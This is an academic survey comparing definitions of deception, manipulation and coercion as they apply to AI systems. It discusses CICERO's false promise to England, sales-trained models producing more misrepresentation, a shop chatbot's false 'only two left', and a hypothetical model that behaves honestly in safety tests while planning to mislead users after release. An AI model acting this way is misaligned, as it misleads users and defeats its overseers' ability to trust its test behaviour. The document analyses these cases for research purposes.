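# Intent-based and effect-based definitions of deception, manipulation, discrimination and coercion by AI systems

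## Four harms and the ways to define them

Philosophers and lawyers define deception, manipulation, discrimination and coercion in several competing ways. Some definitions require the wrongdoer to have had a certain intention, while others require only certain conduct or a certain effect on the victim. The choice of definition often matters little among humans, since most people who threaten or mislead someone mean to do it. With artificial intelligence (AI) systems, it can determine whether an act counts as one of these wrongs, because philosophers disagree about whether such systems have intentions. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, also found no consensus on how to measure intent in an AI system.

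### An everyday case of each

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) separates lying from deceiving. A lie requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false, but a person can deceive with a true remark, by wearing a wedding ring while unmarried, or by staying silent. In one example, John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she went out with Valentino the night before, and she has deceived John if he now believes that the two have not met this week.

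*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) illustrates manipulation with the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans. He has run out of reasons to give her, so he makes her feel guilty for what she prefers. He could also nag, sulk or exaggerate. Most writers place manipulation somewhere between giving people reasons and forcing them.

An employer who dislikes women and fires an employee because she is a woman discriminates against her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* defines discrimination generically as disadvantaging someone because of a trait they have. Most of the dispute is over the words "because of".

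The standard example of coercion is a robber who demands your money or your life. Kiener's *Coercion* explains a threat as a proposal to make people worse off if they do not comply. The victim who hands over the wallet is reasoning well. Carroll and colleagues distinguish coercion from manipulation on this basis, since a coercer relies on the victim's good judgement while a manipulator interferes with it.

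### Motive, intention, knowledge, foresight and effect

Teresa has bought a new dress and asks her husband Jacobo whether it looks good on her. Jacobo thinks it is ugly and too tight, but he says yes. Linguists presented this story to people in Ecuador as an example of a white lie, and it is useful for separating the parts of an action.

An intention is what an agent aims at in acting, whether as an end or as a means. Jacobo aims to make Teresa believe that the dress suits her. His motive, the reason he has that aim, is presumably kindness. He knows, or at least believes, that his answer is false. He may also foresee things he does not aim at, such as Teresa wearing the dress to a party and being uncomfortable all evening. The effect is what actually happens. If Teresa sees through him, Jacobo has lied to her but has not deceived her, because "deceive" implies success.

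If Teresa believes Jacobo, he has deceived her on the traditional definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Jacobo has no bad motive, and he wants Teresa to hold the false belief only as a means of sparing her feelings, just as a swindler uses a victim's false belief as a means of getting money. In both cases, aiming to cause the false belief as a means is enough for an intention to deceive.

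People can commit the other harms from kind or neutral motives too. Irving might manipulate Tonya to keep her from going back to an abusive partner. An employer might bar women from a dangerous job out of concern for their safety. A restaurant owner with no prejudice might turn away applicants of one race because he fears losing racist customers. Coercion is more contested here. A police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" threatens someone to get compliance, but Kiener notes that theorists who count only illegitimate threats would not call it coercion.

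An effect can also occur with no intention behind it. Steffi tells Paul about a talk on Friday on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks the talk is about C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers say that Steffi has deceived him by accident. Many others insist that deceiving is intentional and use "mislead" for causing a false belief, intentionally or not. In another case, Michael has no belief about whether a bridge is safe, but he persuades Gertrude that it is and turns out to be wrong. He intended her to believe it but did not know that it was false. The philosopher Thomas Carson widened the traditional definition to include speakers like Michael, by requiring only that the deceiver not believe the claim to be true.

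### Four families of definition

Under an intent-based definition, the harm occurs only if the actor had a certain intention or motive. Such a definition may also require an effect, as the traditional definition of deception does. Under an act-based definition, whether the harm occurs depends on the kind of conduct, such as making a false statement, regardless of its motive or result. Under an effect-based definition, it depends on how the conduct affects people or is likely to affect them.

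The function-based family comes from biology, where talk of intentions is often inappropriate. When a hog-nosed snake plays dead, predators leave it alone. The snake need not plan this; the behaviour has persisted because it misleads predators. *Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017) builds on this idea and defines a deceptive state as one that has the function of causing misinformation. A function here is roughly the effect that explains why a thing still exists.

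| Harm | Intent-based | Act-based | Effect-based | Function-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Intentionally causing a belief that one thinks false | Making a false statement | Causing someone to believe something false | Misleading conduct that persists because it misleads |
| Manipulation | Trying to lead someone's beliefs, desires or emotions astray | Using a certain tactic, such as a guilt trip | Influence that makes a person decide less well | A tactic that persists because it gets round people's judgement |
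| Discrimination | Disadvantaging someone, with the person's trait as one of the reasons | Applying a rule that names the trait | Disadvantaging people with the trait more than others | A practice that persists because it disadvantages people with the trait |
| Coercion | Threatening someone in order to make the person comply | Making a certain kind of threat | Leaving someone no acceptable choice but to comply | A threat that persists because people give in to it |

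The function-based entries for manipulation, discrimination and coercion extend the biological idea by analogy. The other columns are closer to existing positions, which they simplify somewhat. In a place where fewer Black than white people have finished high school, an employer may hire only people with a high school diploma without ever thinking about race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on discrimination explains that such a rule falls outside the definition if "because of" refers to the employer's reasons, but can fall inside it if the phrase refers to causes. For coercion, *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* distinguishes accounts that focus on the coercer from those that explain coercion by the change in the victim's situation.

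Every family of definitions handles some cases badly. The dictionary definition of deceiving, "to cause to believe what is false", is purely effect-based, so a white object that looks red under a coloured lamp counts as deceiving people. A definition based on false statements excludes Mary's case, since what she told John was true, and it includes people who are joking unless it makes exceptions. Applying a function-based definition requires finding out why a behaviour has persisted, and the history needed for that may be hard to get.

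Intent-based definitions are hard to apply because they require evidence about the actor's mind, and an AI system may not have a mind. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe it as tempting to weaken the definition and call a model deceptive whenever it persistently misleads its users in predictable ways. But they point out that researchers who hope to catch deception by examining a model's internal workings rely on a richer notion, in which those workings matter as well as the effect on users.

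### How training can produce behaviour that nobody requested

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, takes in text and computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. It writes by picking a likely one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. To train the model, the developer starts with a network of adjustable numbers, often billions of them, and a vast collection of human writing. The network predicts what comes next at each point in the writing, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next word or piece more probable.

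The result is a model that imitates its sources very well. Those sources include novels with scheming characters and a great deal of advertising. Carroll and colleagues name imitation as the simplest way a model could come to manipulate people. Developers can try to filter such passages out, but manipulation is often too subtle to detect.

Next, the developer trains the model on judgements of its output. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the model towards answers with high predicted ratings. *Learning to Sell* (2026) contrasts this method, which rewards broadly desirable qualities in conversation, such as helpfulness, with training on rewards that a computer can check. It uses the second method to train an agent that negotiates with several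 buyers at once.

Both methods create incentives, which are features of training or deployment that reward a behaviour, whether or not the system plans to gain from it. If raters cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one and prefer whichever sounds more confident, training will push the model towards sounding confident when it is wrong, even though the developer only wanted good answers. Carroll and colleagues think this may be why language models often sound authoritative while giving false information. They add that an incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, because a model may never discover the behaviour that would be rewarded.

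El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the idea on selling. They took two small language models, Qwen and Llama, and had each write two sales pitches for each of 1,024 electronics products, working from real product descriptions. Twenty simulated customers, played by another language model, said which pitch they preferred. The researchers kept the majority's choice, together with the reasoning that the model had written before it, and threw the other pitch away. They then trained the model to make the winners more probable, by minimising the average of

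−log π(m | a)

where a is the product description, m is the winning text and π(m | a) is the probability that the model gives to writing m when it has a in front of it. The formula has no term for truth. A false pitch that wins the vote counts for exactly as much as an honest one.

After this training, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43% for Qwen and from 2.28% to 2.41% for Llama, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. A variant that also trained the models to predict the customers' comments gave 1.27% for Qwen and 2.60% for Llama. These increases are small, and the larger one for Qwen amounts to about five more misleading pitches in a thousand. The results also don't show that misrepresentation increases sales, because Qwen had the sharpest rise in misrepresentation but hardly became more persuasive, while Llama improved its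 win rate by about six percentage points with a much smaller rise in misrepresentation. The experiment supports the modest claim that rewarding sales can make false claims somewhat more common when nobody has asked for them.

Sales agents trained in a similar way are already dealing with real customers. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), written for the company that makes one such agent, describes a trial on 100 websites between May and September 2026. The company trained its agent on 190,000 pairs of sales replies, rating replies that came before progress towards a purchase above those that came before the customer stalled or left. It also added 34,000 examples that taught the agent not to make claims absent from the shop's catalogue, and a filter that checked prices, discounts and policy statements before customers saw them. Developers can therefore work against this kind of incentive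 if they have thought of it.

### The shop chatbot

Suppose a shop's chatbot, trained to raise sales, tells customers "only two left" when the shelves are full. Nobody, including the developer, wrote the line or asked for it. Training made such replies more frequent because purchases tended to follow them.

The developer who built and trained the system, the deployer (here, the shop) and the system itself could each hold an intention. If the shop's manager had put "say that stock is low" in the chatbot's instructions, the deployer would have intended customers to believe something false, and the chatbot would have done little more than relay the message. A developer who noticed the false lines in testing and released the system anyway would have had knowledge, and perhaps also the intention if the lines were the reason for the release. In the basic example, neither the developer nor the shop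 knows about the false lines, so only the system could have the intention, and whether it does depends on how intention is defined. For Carroll and colleagues, it would be enough that the chatbot could be understood as reasoning or planning about how the line affects some objective. They stress that attributing intent to a system does not release its designers from responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation raises the further possibility that a system manipulates people when its designer took too little care to prevent it.

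Under an intent-based definition of deception, we can't say whether the chatbot deceived anyone until we settle whether it has intentions. Under an act-based definition, its statement counts as deception because it is false, which the stock records prove. Under an effect-based definition, the chatbot deceived the customers who believed the statement but not the one who laughed at it, unless the definition also covers conduct that is merely likely to mislead.

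The function-based answer depends on why the line survived training. If it survived because customers believed it when it was false and hurried to buy, it counts as deceptive. But popular goods do run low, so the training conversations may have included many honest warnings followed by purchases, and the chatbot may have copied them into the wrong situation. The false line would then be closer to a mistake. The same is true of a chatbot that reads an out-of-date stock list. Its statement still gives customers a false belief, but misleading them is not why the line persists.

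The chatbot's false claim that there are "only two left" rushes people into buying without comparing prices, so it may also be manipulative. If the chatbot used the claim mostly on older customers because they had responded to it more often, it might also be discriminating. The claim is not coercive because it contains no threat, but "buy today or I will cancel your earlier order" might be.

Someone defending the shop could try to dismiss all of these charges by arguing that the chatbot has no greed, prejudice or other relevant motive, and therefore cannot deceive, manipulate, discriminate against or coerce anyone. This no-motive argument needs a premise about how to define the harms as well as one about what goes on inside the chatbot.

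## Philosophical definitions of deception

The traditional definition of deception requires an intention to cause a belief that one thinks false, but it does not require a bad motive. A kind liar such as Jacobo can meet it, so a lack of greed or malice is not enough to show that the shop's chatbot does not deceive. A defender could still argue that the chatbot fails to meet the definition because it has no intentions or beliefs.

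Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several definitions that would rule out this defence. Each needs another way to tell deception from an honest mistake, and the definitions differ most in how well they do this.

### Why the traditional definition requires an intention

According to Mahon's entry on lying and deception in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main reason for requiring intent is to exclude accidents and mistakes. Suppose Steffi wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday. She tells Paul so, and he believes her. Under the dictionary definition, she has deceived him, although she has only passed on her own mistake. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan allowed that people can deceive by mistake, while Thomas Carson and Jennifer Saul are among the many who deny it.

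The traditional definition is broad in other respects. It includes deceiving someone by telling the truth. For example, Pavel is going to Pinsk and tells Trofim so, counting on Trofim to distrust him. Trofim assumes that Pavel is lying and concludes that he must be going to Minsk, so Pavel has deceived him. The victim also need not be a person, so long as it can have beliefs, as dogs and chimpanzees perhaps can.

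A lie can turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the man is with his cousins. By coincidence the comrade is in the cemetery, and soldiers find him there. Ibbieta lied, but he did not deceive his interrogators about his comrade's location.

It is also unclear whether a liar has to want to be believed. In one example, a student has cheated in an exam, and the dean knows it but never punishes anyone without a confession. The student denies cheating and expects nobody to believe it. If the denial is a lie, then lying does not require an intention to deceive. *Lying and Deception* reports that several philosophers now hold this view. Evidence about lying therefore cannot settle whether an AI system deceives. A tool that flagged every statement a model internally represents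 as false would catch a denial like the student's, even though it deceives no one, and would miss a misleading answer like Pavel's.

### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for a kind of speech that is neither honest nor a lie. A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, but a student padding out an essay on a book he hasn't read may not care whether his sentences are true, as long as they sound right. Frankfurt wrote that such a speaker "may not deceive us, or even intend to do so" about the facts.

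Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reports that Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied Frankfurt's description of bullshit to chatbots in 2024. They reasoned that a program built to produce convincing text is not concerned with whether the text is true. The more firmly a chatbot's defender insists that the system has no aims regarding what customers believe, the better Frankfurt's description seems to fit.

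One might object that a chatbot can't be indifferent to truth if it is incapable of caring about it. The natural reply is that, unlike other objects that can't care about truth, chatbots produce sentences that people take as information. But Frankfurt also held that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive people about what he is doing, by passing himself off as someone who is trying to inform them. If that attempt is essential, bullshit requires an intention, and the only clear candidates for having one are the people who designed the chatbot to sound knowledgeable. If lack of concern for truth is enough, no intention is needed, but deciding whether a particular model is bullshitting depends partly on measuring whether its statements vary independently of what it represents as true.

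### Functions and signals

Biologists need a concept of deception that excludes accidents without mentioning intentions. Low-ranking male monkeys sometimes give the alarm call for a leopard when a new male tries to join the group. The other monkeys run up trees and the newcomer stays out. This seems like deception rather than a mistake, unless the caller mistook a bush for a leopard.

Artiga and Paternotte's function-based definition separates these cases by their history. False alarms aimed at rivals persist because they mislead, while alarms in general persist because they warn of leopards. The definition also covers behaviour whose function is to keep others from learning something.

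Signalling theory, the study of how animals communicate, usually defines deception by its benefits to the sender instead. A signal is deceptive if it misinforms the receiver and the sender systematically gains from sending it. When a male *Photinus* firefly flashes, a female of the genus *Photuris* may answer with the flash of a *Photinus* female. He flies down to mate and she eats him. This counts as deception even if she has no idea what he believes, because her flash misinforms him and such flashes systematically bring her food.

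Camouflage is a harder case for signalling theory. When a bird flies past a moth that looks like bark, it is doubtful whether the moth has sent a signal, or whether the bird has formed a false belief rather than just failed to notice the moth. The function-based definition easily covers this case, because the colouring spread as a result of birds overlooking the moths that had it. It also excludes lucky concealment, such as when a cat overlooks a brown beetle that happens to land on a brown sofa.

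The same reasoning applies to people. Women in Renaissance Venice used extract of belladonna, a poisonous plant, to widen their pupils, because people found large pupils beautiful. This is plausibly because pupils widen when someone is attracted to the person they are looking at, so artificially widened pupils give a false impression of interest. If that is why the practice caught on, its function was to mislead, even though the women could not have known this and simply wanted to look attractive.

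Many people will feel that the women in the belladonna case deceived nobody. A defender of the function-based definition can answer that deception is separate from blame, and that we feel tricked when we learn that someone's charm was a technique, even one they picked up without thinking. A critic may also suspect that the argument is circular, because it supports the definition only if we already agree that the case involves deception. The case also counts as deception under signalling theories, but this adds only a little support, because those theories leave out intentions too.

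A con artist's new trick creates the opposite difficulty, because it has no history of success to give it a function. The defender can reply that the con artist's planning does have such a history, since it has persisted because earlier tricks worked. That reply is reasonable, but it brings the con artist's mind back into the explanation. For a language model, training provides the required kind of history, though researchers would have to find out which effects of an answer led training to reinforce it.

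### Patterns, benefits and goals

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. They look for a regular pattern of behaviour that tends to create false beliefs and that makes sense as a way of winning a game, pleasing a user or achieving something else. They do not require the system to literally have beliefs or goals.

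One of their main examples is CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Meta tried to make CICERO largely honest. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England was convinced. The false promise fitted a plan that CICERO had already made with Germany, which makes it less likely to have been a glitch.

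The definition is less clear about language models that are not trying to win a game. Park and colleagues exclude confabulation, in which a chatbot makes something up, but include imitation, as when a model repeats the myth that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. A model does both by producing likely text, so it is hard to see why only repeating the myth should count as deception. Perhaps repeating the myth is a more regular pattern, but a model can also invent sources regularly.

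The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, objects that phrases such as "as a way of promoting" an outcome arguably attribute intentions to the system. Park and colleagues reply that for reducing risk, what matters is whether the behaviour would count as deceptive in a human. That test may be good enough for a regulator, but as a definition it relies on the human concept of deception, and whether that concept requires an intention is disputed.

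Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *AI Deception*, start from signalling theory and give a more formal account. At time t, a signaller sends a signal Y to a receiver, who forms a belief X and takes an action A. The signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The action A brings the signaller an actual or potential gain.
- A is a rational response for someone who believes X.
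- X is out of line with what the signaller believes, whether or not X is false.

Under one definition, deception in a long interaction is sustained if the receiver's beliefs keep drifting from reality in a way that benefits the signaller.

This definition avoids attributing intentions to models, as Chen and colleagues say it does. But the condition on X mentions the signaller's belief, so anyone who doubts that a model has beliefs will doubt that the definition applies to it. Elsewhere in the survey, Chen and colleagues refer simply to false beliefs, which would avoid this problem.

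It is also unclear what it means for a model to gain. Tarsney raises this objection to an earlier signalling definition by Kenton and colleagues, who suggested identifying a system's benefit from its training objective or from objectives inferred from its behaviour in new situations. Tarsney finds the training objective too narrow and thinks that inferring objectives from behaviour brings back most of the difficulty of attributing preferences. A defender of signalling definitions could accept some of that difficulty in order to exclude accidental false signals, because the gain explains why a false signal would recur.

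Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, defines the capacity to deceive rather than the act of deceiving. At a minimum, a system can deceive if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Dung uses "goal" to mean only something that helps explain or predict what the system does. Systems that meet this condition can differ along five dimensions: how skilful they are, how much they learn, how inclined they are to deceive, how explicit their internal representations are, and how much they know about their own situation. A poker program, for example, might be highly skilled but know nothing beyond the game. Dung can therefore count simple systems as able to deceive without treating them as equal to human deceivers.

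### Tarsney's standard for AI statements

Tarsney gives up the traditional definition for a practical reason. When a model invents a slander about a real person, there may be no human who meant to deceive. A political campaign might send thousands of individually written messages, some of them misleading, without anyone on its staff knowing what they contain. Tarsney also argues that AI needs stricter rules than people do, because it can produce huge amounts of persuasive text, it may become more persuasive than any human, and people may come to trust it as blindly as drivers already trust navigation apps.

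One of Tarsney's three requirements for a suitable definition is that it cover more than literal falsehoods. A politician who plans to raise everyone's taxes can say that "some people" may pay more without saying anything false. Evans and colleagues preferred to hold AI to a standard of truthfulness and let users ask follow-up questions, such as whether an impartial auditor would find the last answer misleading. Tarsney replies that people reading an advertisement usually can't ask questions, and that a capable system might discourage the right ones.

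The definition must also not depend on the mental states of the system or of a human standing in for it, because the danger to be controlled is the effect of the statements on people. It must measure that effect against the listener's own informed view instead of an expert's opinion of what she ought to think. Otherwise, a system could hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects to leave people with the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, and still count as honest.

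To meet the last requirement, Tarsney introduces semi-ideal conditions. A person is in semi-ideal conditions for a question or choice if someone has presented her with all the relevant information available to humanity, for instance on the public internet, and she has had enough time to think, given how hard the matter is. Tarsney does not assume that she draws the right conclusions, reasons well or has unlimited time. He keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could put real people in something like them and see what happens.

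A statement is then deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. Suppose she gives a probability p to a claim, would endorse a probability q after looking into it properly, and gives it a probability r after hearing the statement. The statement has deceived her if

|r − q| > |p − q|

A buyer thinks a used car is 50% likely to be reliable, and would say 70% after reading everything about it. A sales pitch that lowers her estimate to 40% is deceptive because it moves her further from that informed view. A pitch that raises it to 95% is also deceptive, because her estimate goes from 20 points too low to 25 points too high. A pitch that raises it to 80% is not deceptive, even if it contains a falsehood, because it leaves her closer to her informed view of the car's reliability.

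The definition of manipulation has the same structure, with choices in place of beliefs. A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the listener's behaviour further from what she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. In the simplest version, the statement leads her to choose a different option from the one she would have chosen without it, and if informed, she would judge the new option worse for her actual circumstances. The definition refers to her actual circumstances because an informed person and an uninformed one may have different reasons. For example, her informed self does not need to find out more, but can see that her uninformed self should.

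The shop chatbot's "only two left" is manipulative if it makes a customer buy at once when, if informed, she would have judged herself better off comparing prices. If she would have endorsed buying at once anyway, the claim only deceives her about the stock. Unlike Carroll and colleagues, Tarsney does not require manipulation to be covert, because people can know that an advertisement is influencing them and still buy the product. Tarsney also does not require manipulation to bypass rational deliberation, because a trusted adviser may do that too, by being so reliable that people simply follow the advice.

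Testing a model against this standard means comparing people's beliefs and choices before they see its output, after they see it, and after a proper investigation. Tarsney concedes that this would take thousands of hours of work for each model, and proposes training other AI systems to do much of the checking. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) apply a related idea in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. They treat outputs as potentially deceptive whether a model produces them "intentionally or inadvertently", and measure deception in conversations by belief misalignment.

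Because Tarsney's definition leaves out rationality, it cannot easily avoid treating some accurate corrections as deceptive. Suppose a committed conspiracy theorist would become more convinced after reading all the evidence and thinking about it for a month. A plain true statement that made him doubt the conspiracy would move him away from the belief he would endorse, so it would count as deceptive. Tarsney could answer that the alternative is to let developers or regulators decide which beliefs are rational, which is the paternalism the definition was meant to prevent. That answer has some force in partisan political disputes, but much less when the question is whether the Earth is flat.

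### Beliefs and desires for simple machines

In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann argues that definitions based on behaviour can count honest mistakes as deception. For example, a woman believes it is Tuesday when it is Monday because her phone shows the wrong date. A friend mocks her for this, so she shows him the phone to stop him, and he is convinced. She has moved him away from the belief he would hold with full information, and his false belief serves her goal of not being laughed at. If applied to people, Tarsney's and Dung's definitions would make her a deceiver, although she has only made a mistake.

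The same can happen with a chatbot. Suppose its training data include forum posts claiming that there is a seahorse emoji, and the chatbot has come to represent this as true. When a user asks whether the emoji exists, the chatbot says yes and links to one of the posts. Thormann accepts that this may be deceptive in some minimal sense, but denies that it is strategic, since the answer agrees with what the system represents as true.

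Thormann's solution keeps the structure of the traditional definition but replaces its mental states with less demanding ones, called g-beliefs and g-desires (the g stands for "generalized"). These are internal states that together have the function of causing behaviour that brings about what the system g-desires if what it g-believes is true. They must also combine flexibly, so that changing either can change the behaviour. A thermostat qualifies because its temperature reading is a g-belief, its target setting is a g-desire, and a change in either can switch the heating on or off. A table does not qualify because it can't respond differently to different combinations.

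A system then strategically deceives someone if all of the following hold:

- Its behaviour causes the victim to believe something false, or prevents a true belief.
- It g-believes the truth of the matter.
- The behaviour results from its g-desire that the victim be misled, together with its g-belief that the behaviour will have this effect.

A thermostat can't do this because it has no states about what anyone believes. Thormann uses "function" in the same historical sense as Artiga and Paternotte, but applies it to the system's internal states rather than to the misleading behaviour.

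This excludes much of what other researchers call deception. An opossum that plays dead as a reflex does not deceive strategically, and neither does a model that flatters users only because contradicting them earned poor ratings in training. Similarly, the forum post *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes models that act embarrassed when caught overselling their work and then do it again, whereas a person would typically cover it up or become defensive. If that is right, much dishonest-looking behaviour has no coherent motivation.

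Tarsney would presumably answer that a persuasive system is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Thormann agrees, but argues that a system that tracks what its listeners know can tailor a falsehood to each of them, and so is more likely to succeed than one that misleads by reflex. Thormann also grants that neither Tarsney nor Dung was defining strategic deception, since Tarsney set out to define deceptive statements and Dung a minimal capacity for deception. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks. We can use an effect-based standard to identify statements that need correcting, and Thormann's definition to identify systems that are likely to find new ways to mislead.

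### Five cases

The definitions come apart on quite ordinary examples. In each of these, assume that the listener is taken in.

- A calculator with a broken circuit shows 54 as the answer to 7 × 8.
- A chatbot supports a claim by citing an article that does not exist.
- A car maker's chatbot truthfully mentions that a model won a safety award, but not that a competitor's car won one from a more credible organisation.
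- A teacher tells children that electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun.
- A model answers honestly throughout its safety tests so that its developers will trust it, while planning to mislead users after release.

| Definition | Calculator | Invented citation | Selective answer | Simplification | Model under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | No | Only if intended to mislead | Yes, if intended to mislead | Only if the teacher wants the false part believed | Yes, if it has beliefs and intentions |
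| Function-based | No | If such citations persist because they mislead | If the omission persists because it misleads | Probably not | If honest test answers persist because they mislead |
| Park and colleagues | No | Not if it is mere confabulation | If it is part of a pattern that serves sales | Probably not | Yes, but the pattern may appear too late |
| Chen and colleagues | No | If learned, repeated and useful to the system | If the system gains | Only if the teacher gains | Yes |
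| Tarsney | Yes | Yes | If it moves the buyer from her informed view | On some questions | Perhaps not |
| Dung | No | If the false belief serves the system's goals | If the false belief serves the system's goals | If the false belief serves the teacher's goals | Yes |
| Thormann | No | Not if it is an incidental error | Yes, with the right g-beliefs and g-desires | Only if the teacher wants the false part believed | Yes, with the right g-beliefs and g-desires |

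Of these definitions, only Tarsney's would count the calculator as deceptive, if we extended it from language models to calculators. That sounds absurd if "deceptive" is an accusation but reasonable if it is a warning, which is closer to how Tarsney wants to use the word.

Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases in which a model invents a citation. If the model lacks access to real references and produces a plausible one instead, it has made an error. If users happen to be impressed and rate the answer highly, it is a lucky error. It becomes deception when the model consistently produces such citations to gain trust or influence decisions. They propose three signs of deception: the false signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the model, it recurs and strengthens in similar contexts, and controlled interventions show that it changes what people believe and do. This is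 the most usable part of their account because an investigator can check all three signs without deciding whether the model has intentions.

The car maker's answer contains no falsehood, so a rule against false statements would not cover it. Most of the definitions count it as deceptive under some condition, but the conditions differ. If the car is the safest on the market, and the buyer would have concluded so from all the evidence, then on Tarsney's definition the chatbot has not deceived her about the car's safety, even if someone cynically designed it to leave things out. On the traditional definition, the designer would not have deceived her about that either, because her belief is true, but may have tried to.

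Concealment can also be harmless or even beneficial. Williams and colleagues imagine a model that withholds diagnostic information from someone with chest pain and tells the person to get emergency care. They point out that a detector for hidden information might flag both this model and one that hides its ability to write malware, and that developers need ethical judgement to treat the two differently.

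On the traditional definition, the teacher is deceiving the children, though with a kind motive, if the teacher wants them to believe that electrons follow neat orbits and knows that they don't. It isn't deception if the teacher is offering a rough picture. On Tarsney's definition, the lesson might move a child closer to the truth about whether atoms have a nucleus and further from it about how electrons move, so it would be deceptive about the second question but not the first. But an informed adult might well endorse the planetary picture as appropriate for a ten-year-old, and Tarsney's use of "endorse" could cover that kind of approval.

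A model that behaves well in tests is the hardest case for definitions based only on behaviour and its effects. Semi-ideal conditions include all the information available to humanity, but that may not include the model's plan. In that case, developers who studied every public record and test result would still conclude that the model was trustworthy, so its answers have not moved them away from their informed view. Tarsney could reply that a model's internal workings count as available information once researchers can read them. Tarsney also accepts that facts about internal states might help predict which systems will mislead people in new circumstances.

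Thormann takes this case as a reason to look inside models, and suggests starting with tests of whether a model represents the effect its answer will have on the listener's beliefs, and whether disrupting that representation makes it worse at deceiving. Existing experiments have found internal patterns that track whether a statement is true and what a character in a story believes, but Thormann concedes that nobody has yet shown that such patterns drive deception in the required way. *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* is more pessimistic, predicting that even with far more results about the algorithms inside models, researchers still couldn't build a reliable detector, because they don't know how those algorithms relate to states such as intending to deceive.

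## Philosophical definitions of manipulation and coercion

A guilt trip can work without false statements, so falsehood alone can't distinguish manipulation from ordinary influence. Many philosophers instead look at the manipulator's state of mind. Some require a deliberate plan, while others require only carelessness. A machine could meet some of these requirements much more easily than others.

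### From a hidden plan to carelessness

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. Influence is covert if its targets are unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. In one example, a psychiatrist's advertisements appear only to people who seem depressed, at the times of day when they probably feel worst.

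To meet this definition, a machine would have to intend the influence, try to hide it and pick out a weakness. An advertising system can pick out weaknesses in a statistical sense, by learning when each person is most likely to click. It is much less clear that it tries to hide anything, since it may have no representation of what people notice. Susser and colleagues largely avoid the problem by defining online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence another person, so the intention belongs to whoever uses the technology. If no human intended the shop chatbot's "only two left", nobody can be accused of manipulation under this definition.

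Robert Noggle's 1996 definition, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats manipulative action as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs ought to be true, emotions ought to fit the situation, and people ought to pay most attention to what matters most to their choice. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous even though his wife is faithful.

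On this version, the manipulator must also regard the belief or emotion they are trying to produce as faulty. A mother who thinks her son ought to be ashamed does not manipulate him by shaming him, even if she is wrong. To manipulate someone, a machine would therefore need its own standards for beliefs and emotions, and would have to try to produce ones that fall short. A chatbot that internally represents the shelves as full could perhaps do this by trying to make a customer believe they are not. It is harder to say what would count as the chatbot's view of how anxious a customer should be.

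For Jason Hanna and others, manipulation requires trying to produce a mental state that is in fact faulty, whether or not the manipulator considers it faulty. A machine would therefore need an aim but no standard of its own for what counts as faulty. Anne Barnhill's definition requires neither a standard nor an attempt. It covers direct influence that makes a person fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically not in her interest, which brings it close to an effect-based definition.

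Marcia Baron argued in 2014 that manipulation requires only the aim of getting people to do what one wants, combined with recklessness about how one does it. The manipulator need not be aware of this aim or want to mislead anyone. A system trained to raise sales plausibly has something like this aim. If recklessness means ignoring a known risk, the system can be reckless only if it represents the risk that its methods mislead people. If recklessness only means failing to take that risk into account, most systems that influence people without any check on their methods would be reckless.

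Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. The presents look like a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan does not consciously intend this. Manne suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone with a stricter view can deny that Joan manipulates anyone, but adds that young children seem to manipulate people before they are capable of complicated intentions.

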